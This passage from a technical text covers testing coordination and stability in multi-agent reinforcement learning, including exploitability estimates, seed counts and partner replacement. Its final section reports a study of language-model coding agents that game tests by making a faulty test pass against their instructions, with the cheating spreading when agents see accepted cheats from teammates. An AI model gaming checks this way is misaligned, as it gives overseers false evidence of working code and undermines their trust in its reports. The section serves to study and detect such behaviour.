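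*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, October 2026) instead used a language model to describe distinct styles of play and write a program for each. It tested cooperators with scripted partners absent from training. The table gives the reward with the least compatible of these partners, averaged over five runs.

| How the training partners were made | Rendezvous | Foraging | Predator and prey | Overcooked |
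|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play from different random seeds | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.0 |
| Self-play, including half-trained versions | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.0 |
| Training for varied actions | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| Training for incompatible habits | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11.2 |
| Programs written by a language model | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |

The language model's partners gave the best result in every task, but the lead in rendezvous was negligible. In Overcooked, the soup-cooking game, the standard deviation between runs was 44.6, larger than the mean. The self-play populations in that game mostly fetched onions, so cooperators trained with them never learned to do it and failed with partners that left the onions to them.

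The number of distinct partners also affected how well cooperators worked with new ones. Teiletche and colleagues kept the Overcooked population at eight and filled it with copies of one to eight different programs. With one or two programs, every cooperator scored about zero with at least one new partner. With three or more, the worst score rose sharply, to an average of up to 39.

They also compared the programs to partners trained on reward functions that a language model wrote for the same descriptions. The model that wrote the programs also judged the results, rating the programs as following their descriptions in 66% of episodes and the reward-trained partners in 43%. Cooperators trained with the programs earned more in all four tasks.

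Training with more varied partners doesn't always help agents work with new ones. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) built the most behaviourally diverse population in their Overcooked comparison, but the cooperators trained with it did worse with new partners. This may be because partners can differ in many small movements and still divide the work in the same way.

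Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that partner diversity alone is often not enough. They block certain states during training to create virtual variations of the environment, and report better coordination with new partners, including people.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the environment in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained partners on many generated layouts, then trained a cooperator with those partners on such layouts. The cooperator in this system, CECP, also learned to predict the next state, which partly depends on what the partner will do. In a task where two agents had to meet at one of two goals, agents trained only by self-play on varied layouts scored about half as much as CECP when both the partner and the goal locations were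 new. Agents trained in a single environment failed whenever the goals moved.

The team tested CECP on Overcooked's five standard layouts and 100 generated ones, none of which it had trained on. On average, it beat the earlier methods on the standard layouts, although most of those methods had trained on these layouts. Two of these methods used more diverse training partners than CECP did, as measured by the partners' action choices. In a further test, 73 people each played one 200-step game with each of six agents on one of two standard layouts. CECP earned the highest average return, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

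CECP's network stops learning before it meets a new partner, but it can still adapt because it keeps a memory of the current episode. In one situation, when its partner was well trained, it put its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to add the last one. When the partner was half-trained, it tended to carry the onion to a pot that needed only one more, so that at least one soup would cook. A designer can therefore fix an agent's policy and still let its behaviour respond to a partner, provided the policy can depend on history as well as the current state.

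## Testing stability and adaptation in a trained system

The specification for the two robots limits how far their policies may stray and how much reward they may lose after a change. The convergence theorems rarely cover neural networks, so the designer has to check these limits by experiment. The order of the tests matters because a recovery time, for example, means little if the policies had not settled before the change.

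### Measuring late movement

Late in training, the designer saves every agent's policy at intervals and finds the largest change in any action probability between two saved copies, $\pi^k$ and $\pi^l$:

$$M = \max_{i,s,a}\left|\pi_i^{k}(a \mid s) - \pi_i^{l}(a \mid s)\right|.$$

For a neural network, a fixed sample of states can stand in for all of them.

The reward curve cannot replace this measurement. The following example uses invented numbers. Two gradient learners circle the equilibrium of matching pennies, and the designer saves four copies per circuit.

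| Saved copy | Agent 1 plays heads | Agent 2 plays heads | Average reward of each | Agent 1 could gain | Agent 2 could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Each agent's gains in one part of the circuit cancel its losses in another, so its average reward over whole circuits stays at 0, the same as at equilibrium. But the probabilities move by 0.4 between successive copies, and one agent can always gain 0.8 by switching to a best response. Saving one copy per circuit would also hide this movement, so the intervals between copies should be irregular.

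A designer who can observe only the agents' actions can test for stability by checking whether the frequencies of those actions change. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, compared how often each joint action occurred in the first and second halves of the last 10,000 rounds. They called a match stable if no frequency differed by more than 0.02. To check the test, they applied it to agents whose policies never change, and it wrongly labelled 8% of matches between two uniformly random agents as unstable. The test can also miss a cycle. If the agents repeat a cycle every 1,000 rounds, each half contains five full cycles and the frequencies match.

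Policies can also stop changing because the learning steps have become tiny, so the designer has to check whether any agent could still gain by switching to a different policy.

### Estimating exploitability by retraining

To do this, the designer freezes all agents but one and retrains that one to earn as much as it can, then repeats the process for each agent. Averaging the gains gives an estimate of exploitability:

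$$e(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max_{\pi_i'} J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi)\right].$$

In the matching pennies example, exploitability is 0.4 for every saved copy. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this formula because tests against fixed opponents can favour agents that exploit those opponents' particular flaws but have serious weaknesses of their own.

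Retraining is unnecessary if the designer can compute best responses exactly. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) provides software that computes them for five two-player games, each with millions of decision situations, usually in 30 to 90 seconds. *NashDreamer* (2026) has since used the software for one of these games. For larger games, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposed learning the best response by search and reinforcement learning. This method learned to exploit even an agent trained with AlphaZero, an algorithm known for its strength at chess and Go.

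Exploitability is defined by the best possible policy, so the estimate is too low when retraining finds a weaker one. At copy A, agent 2's best response is to always play tails, which gains 0.8. If retraining stops when agent 2 plays tails 75% of the time, the gain is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.2 instead of 0.4. A clearly positive estimate proves that some agent can gain by changing its policy, but an estimate near zero may only mean that retraining failed.

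This can distort comparisons between systems. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) tested agents for a seven-player board game. Agents from two of the new training methods looked less exploitable than an agent trained to imitate existing games when the exploiters were built from a few samples, but the comparison was unclear against the strongest exploiters found. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), exploiters of an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker averaged about 1.0 per round against an early version and 0.25 against more advanced ones. The agent may have lost most of its weaknesses, or the remaining ones may have been harder to find.

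A designer can strengthen the test in several ways. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three responses by different methods and uses the best result. The designer should score the selected response on fresh episodes, since the best of several noisy scores is probably too high. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) starts the exploiter as a copy of the frozen agent, so it plays competently from the start. An exploiter of the paper's basic agent scored at least 54%, compared with an equal share of 14.3%.

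In *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?*, Naboulsi (2026) calibrated retraining on policies whose exploitability was already known, which shows the smallest weakness retraining can detect. The game was a simulated takeover auction. On a version small enough for exact calculation, one learner's final policies had an exploitability of 0.052, while its average policy had 0.021. Another learner with too high a learning rate cycled with an exploitability near 0.40.

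### Repeating training from many seeds

A seed determines the random numbers in a training run, including those that set the starting policies. Repeating training with different seeds shows which equilibria the agents reach and how often. The designer should report how many runs ended in each outcome as well as the average reward, because an average over runs that reach two different equilibria may not match the reward at either.

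A small number of seeds can miss a rare outcome. If one run in ten ends at a bad equilibrium, ten seeds miss it 35% of the time, and reducing that chance below 5% takes 29 seeds. The two-robot specification requires success in at least 95% of runs. To show this with 95% confidence, the designer needs 59 runs without a failure.

Comparing algorithms by average performance can require many random seeds. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning, the confidence interval narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it was still about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. *Position* (2024) argues that reliably identifying the best algorithm on a benchmark can take hundreds or thousands of seeds. Checking whether one system meets its specification usually takes far fewer.

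After choosing settings by their test results, the designer should train again with new seeds, because the best settings may have scored well by chance. Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 configurations of each algorithm on each game with three seeds, then reran the best five with ten new seeds.

When software searches for the reward function, the designer should repeat the search as well as the training. *GARDEN* (2026) trained agents with the same ten seeds under every reward it compared, which makes the comparison fairer. But it developed each reward only once, so the seeds do not show how much the result would vary if the search were repeated.

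### Disturbing the policies

To test whether agents return to an equilibrium, the designer changes their policies by a known amount and lets learning continue. In the stag hunt where hunting hare gives a reward of 3, gradient learners return to stag if their probabilities of hunting stag sum to more than 1.5. Suppose both always hunt stag and the designer lowers one agent's probability to 0.7. The sum is 1.7, so they return to stag. If the designer lowers both to 0.7, the sum is 1.4 and they end up hunting hare. Disturbing one agent at a time would therefore make the equilibrium look more stable than it is.

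The test covers only the disturbances that the designer tries. Even an undisturbed team may fail from unusual starting positions, which random trials seldom find. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) search for these positions using a warning sign specific to teams, disagreement between agents about future reward. Agents that share a reward should roughly agree on how much they can get from a given state. If one estimates 100 and another 20, at least one is wrong, and they may fail to coordinate.

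The DisQ method runs a test only if this disagreement exceeds a threshold. An episode counts as a failure if its total reward falls below a level set from ordinary episodes, such as two standard deviations below their mean. In most configurations across four environments, DisQ found more failures than random testing or a genetic algorithm without this filter. DisQ measures disagreement only in the starting state, so it misses disagreements that arise later in an episode. A low total reward also does not prove that poor coordination caused the failure.

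### Replacing a partner and changing the environment

The next test replaces one agent and leaves the environment alone. The designer needs to know $V_{\mathrm{BR}}$, the value of a best response to the new partner. The loss at pass $t$ is $\ell_t = V_{\mathrm{BR}} - r_t$, where $r_t$ is the average reward under the agent's current policy. Three numbers then describe the recovery:

- **Immediate loss** is the loss on the first pass after the change.
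- **Recovery time** is the number of passes until the loss falls within the tolerance and stays there.
- **Total loss** is the sum of the losses over a fixed period.

Suppose both robots have been going left, and robot 1's new partner always goes right. In an invented run, robot 1 keeps going left for 40 passes and then shifts steadily to going right over the next 60. Its immediate loss is 10, it comes within the tolerance of 0.5 after 97 passes, and its total loss is about 700, which meets the specification's limit of 1,000. If it had gone left for all 97 passes and then switched at once, its recovery time would have been the same, but its total loss would have been 970.

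*AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of poker agents, instead divides the agent's reward by the best-response value, which makes results comparable across opponents. This works only if that value is positive. If robot 1's partner always goes straight, the best robot 1 can get is −5. Going straight as well would get it −10, for a misleading score of 2.

Agents from different training runs make convenient new partners. Suppose half the runs of the two-robot game end with both robots going left and half with both going right, so every original pair earns 10. If the designer then picks robot 1 and robot 2 at random from different runs, only half the new pairs match and earn 10. In a quarter of the pairs, robot 1 goes left and robot 2 goes right, which earns 0. In the last quarter they do the reverse, collide and earn −10, so the average is 2.5. Each run is stable, but the robots have learned to work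 only with partners that share their convention.

The designer should run this test both with learning on and with it off. Any recovery with learning off comes from the agent's memory of recent events, while changes to the policy may also contribute when learning is on.

The designer then restores the original partner and changes the dynamics, because if both changed at once, the designer could not tell which caused the loss. The agents may also have fallen short of their best before the change. For a single agent, Qian and colleagues divide the gap between performance in training and in use into a part due to the changed environment and a part due to the algorithm. A simple substitute is to measure the shortfall just before the change and report it separately.

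Recovery has to be measured by reward. After the left-hand passage closes, for example, the robots can settle on the equilibrium worth −5 and still lose more than the specification allows.

### Scoring the designer's real objective

A system can pass all the tests of stability and still do its job badly. Suppose two warehouse robots can move a heavy crate together or carry small boxes alone, with the rewards of the same stag hunt. Moving the crate pays 4 each, and carrying boxes always pays 3. The warehouse needs the crates to complete its orders. These are invented results from 20 training runs:

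| Test | 14 runs that settled on boxes | 6 runs that settled on crates |
|---|---|---|
| Late movement of policies | 0 | 0 |
| Exploitability | 0 | 0 |
| Return after a small disturbance | Yes | Yes |
| Team reward per round | 6 | 8 |
| Crates moved per 100 rounds | 0 | 100 |

The average team reward is 6.6, or 83% of the maximum, but 14 of the 20 teams never complete an order. Exploitability cannot detect this problem because it measures only what one agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.

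The measure of success should come from the task. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe a traffic-signal study that trained agents on local traffic conditions and judged them by travel time, queue length and the number of vehicles that arrived. If the agents serve different people, the distribution of rewards may matter too. One fairness score multiplies the agents' returns together. Returns of 10 and 1 score 10, while returns of 3 and 3 score 9, so the score can rank a very unequal result above an equal one. Reporting each agent's return makes the inequality visible.

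The designer should also keep the full record of each test. *Rollout Cards* (Masters and Liu, 2026) documents 37 cases in which a different reporting rule can change the success rate, cost or timing calculated from the same behaviour. With the full records, another person can apply a different rule without repeating the experiment.

### Large comparisons of learning algorithms

Before Zawadzki and colleagues' study, most experiments had tested a new algorithm against one or two others on a few games. The study paired each of 11 algorithms with itself and every other in 600 two-agent repeated games from 13 families, for a total of 72,600 matches of 100,000 rounds each. The researchers scaled rewards to between 0 and 1 and analysed the last 10,000 rounds of each match.

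Ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the other agent, had the highest average reward, at 0.714. The gradient method $\mathrm{RV}_{\sigma(t)}$ averaged 0.710, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Random play averaged 0.480. Q-learning also had the lowest average regret, although it has no theoretical guarantee of low regret.

Most matches settled into stationary play, including 87% of those involving GIGA-WoLF, the least stable algorithm. Fewer reached a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. AWESOME did so in 54% of its matches. It nearly always reached one in self-play, but it earned less there than against other algorithms. Its implementation used the first equilibrium that its solver found, which was often a poor one. Algorithms generally earned more when they played closer to an equilibrium, but in some games, such as the Traveler's Dilemma, they earned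 less.

In 440 matches, at least one algorithm chose exactly the wrong action in every recorded round. In nearly half of these, fictitious play or an algorithm built on it was playing itself in a game that rewards choosing different actions. The two copies kept switching actions at the same time, like the two robots that kept meeting in the same search zone.

The study provides more evidence about stability than about adaptation. Neither the games nor the learning algorithms changed partway through a match, and Q-learning had almost stopped exploring by the recorded rounds. Zawadzki and colleagues ran each match only once, so they could not show how often different seeds led to different equilibria. They took most settings from earlier papers and noted that better tuning might have changed the ranking.

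Rudolph and colleagues showed in 2025 how much tuning can matter. They compared ordinary policy gradient methods with algorithms specialised for two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. Over 7,000 training runs, the specialised algorithms failed to outperform the ordinary methods, which many researchers had believed would fail in these games. The best results came with entropy bonuses weighted between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries use 0.01 or less by default. The experiment covered five games, four of them similar, and stopped every run at 10 million steps, so the ranking may not hold in other games or longer runs.

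Its measure of performance is exploitability, which, unlike Zawadzki and colleagues' average reward, gives each pair of policies a score that does not depend on which opponents the researcher included. Head-to-head results can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In cooperative tasks, the corresponding risk is a narrow set of test environments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that methods can overfit to the fixed maps of the StarCraft benchmark. The benchmark's second version generates new scenarios to counter this.

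### Agents that learn to cheat from one another

Adaptation can also make a system worse. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial language models. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions were not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents that made the faulty test pass were therefore cheating.

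Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and the effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

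Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop the copying. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats also cheated. The behaviour also carried over to a second problem with an empty record. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on the new problem, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

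Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Copying was probably not the only cause, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none cheated when the record was empty. On the second problem, no agent in the networks cheated, so the spread also depends on the task.

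Testing single agents under the original instructions would have found a cheating rate of 7% and missed the effect of teammates. Adding one sentence from the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, could have revealed part of the problem, because 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence. Even then, testing single agents could not have shown how cheating spreads between neighbours or whether warnings stop it.

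Checking the models for changes would not have helped either, because their weights stayed fixed while the agents changed their behaviour in response to what they read. The partner-replacement test can detect this change if one replacement is a cheater whose work the system accepts and the designer scores compliance with the rules separately from the visible tests.

Honest agents' warnings work better before a cheat is marked as accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed the cheat without a label, but 82% did when the record labelled it accepted. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then.
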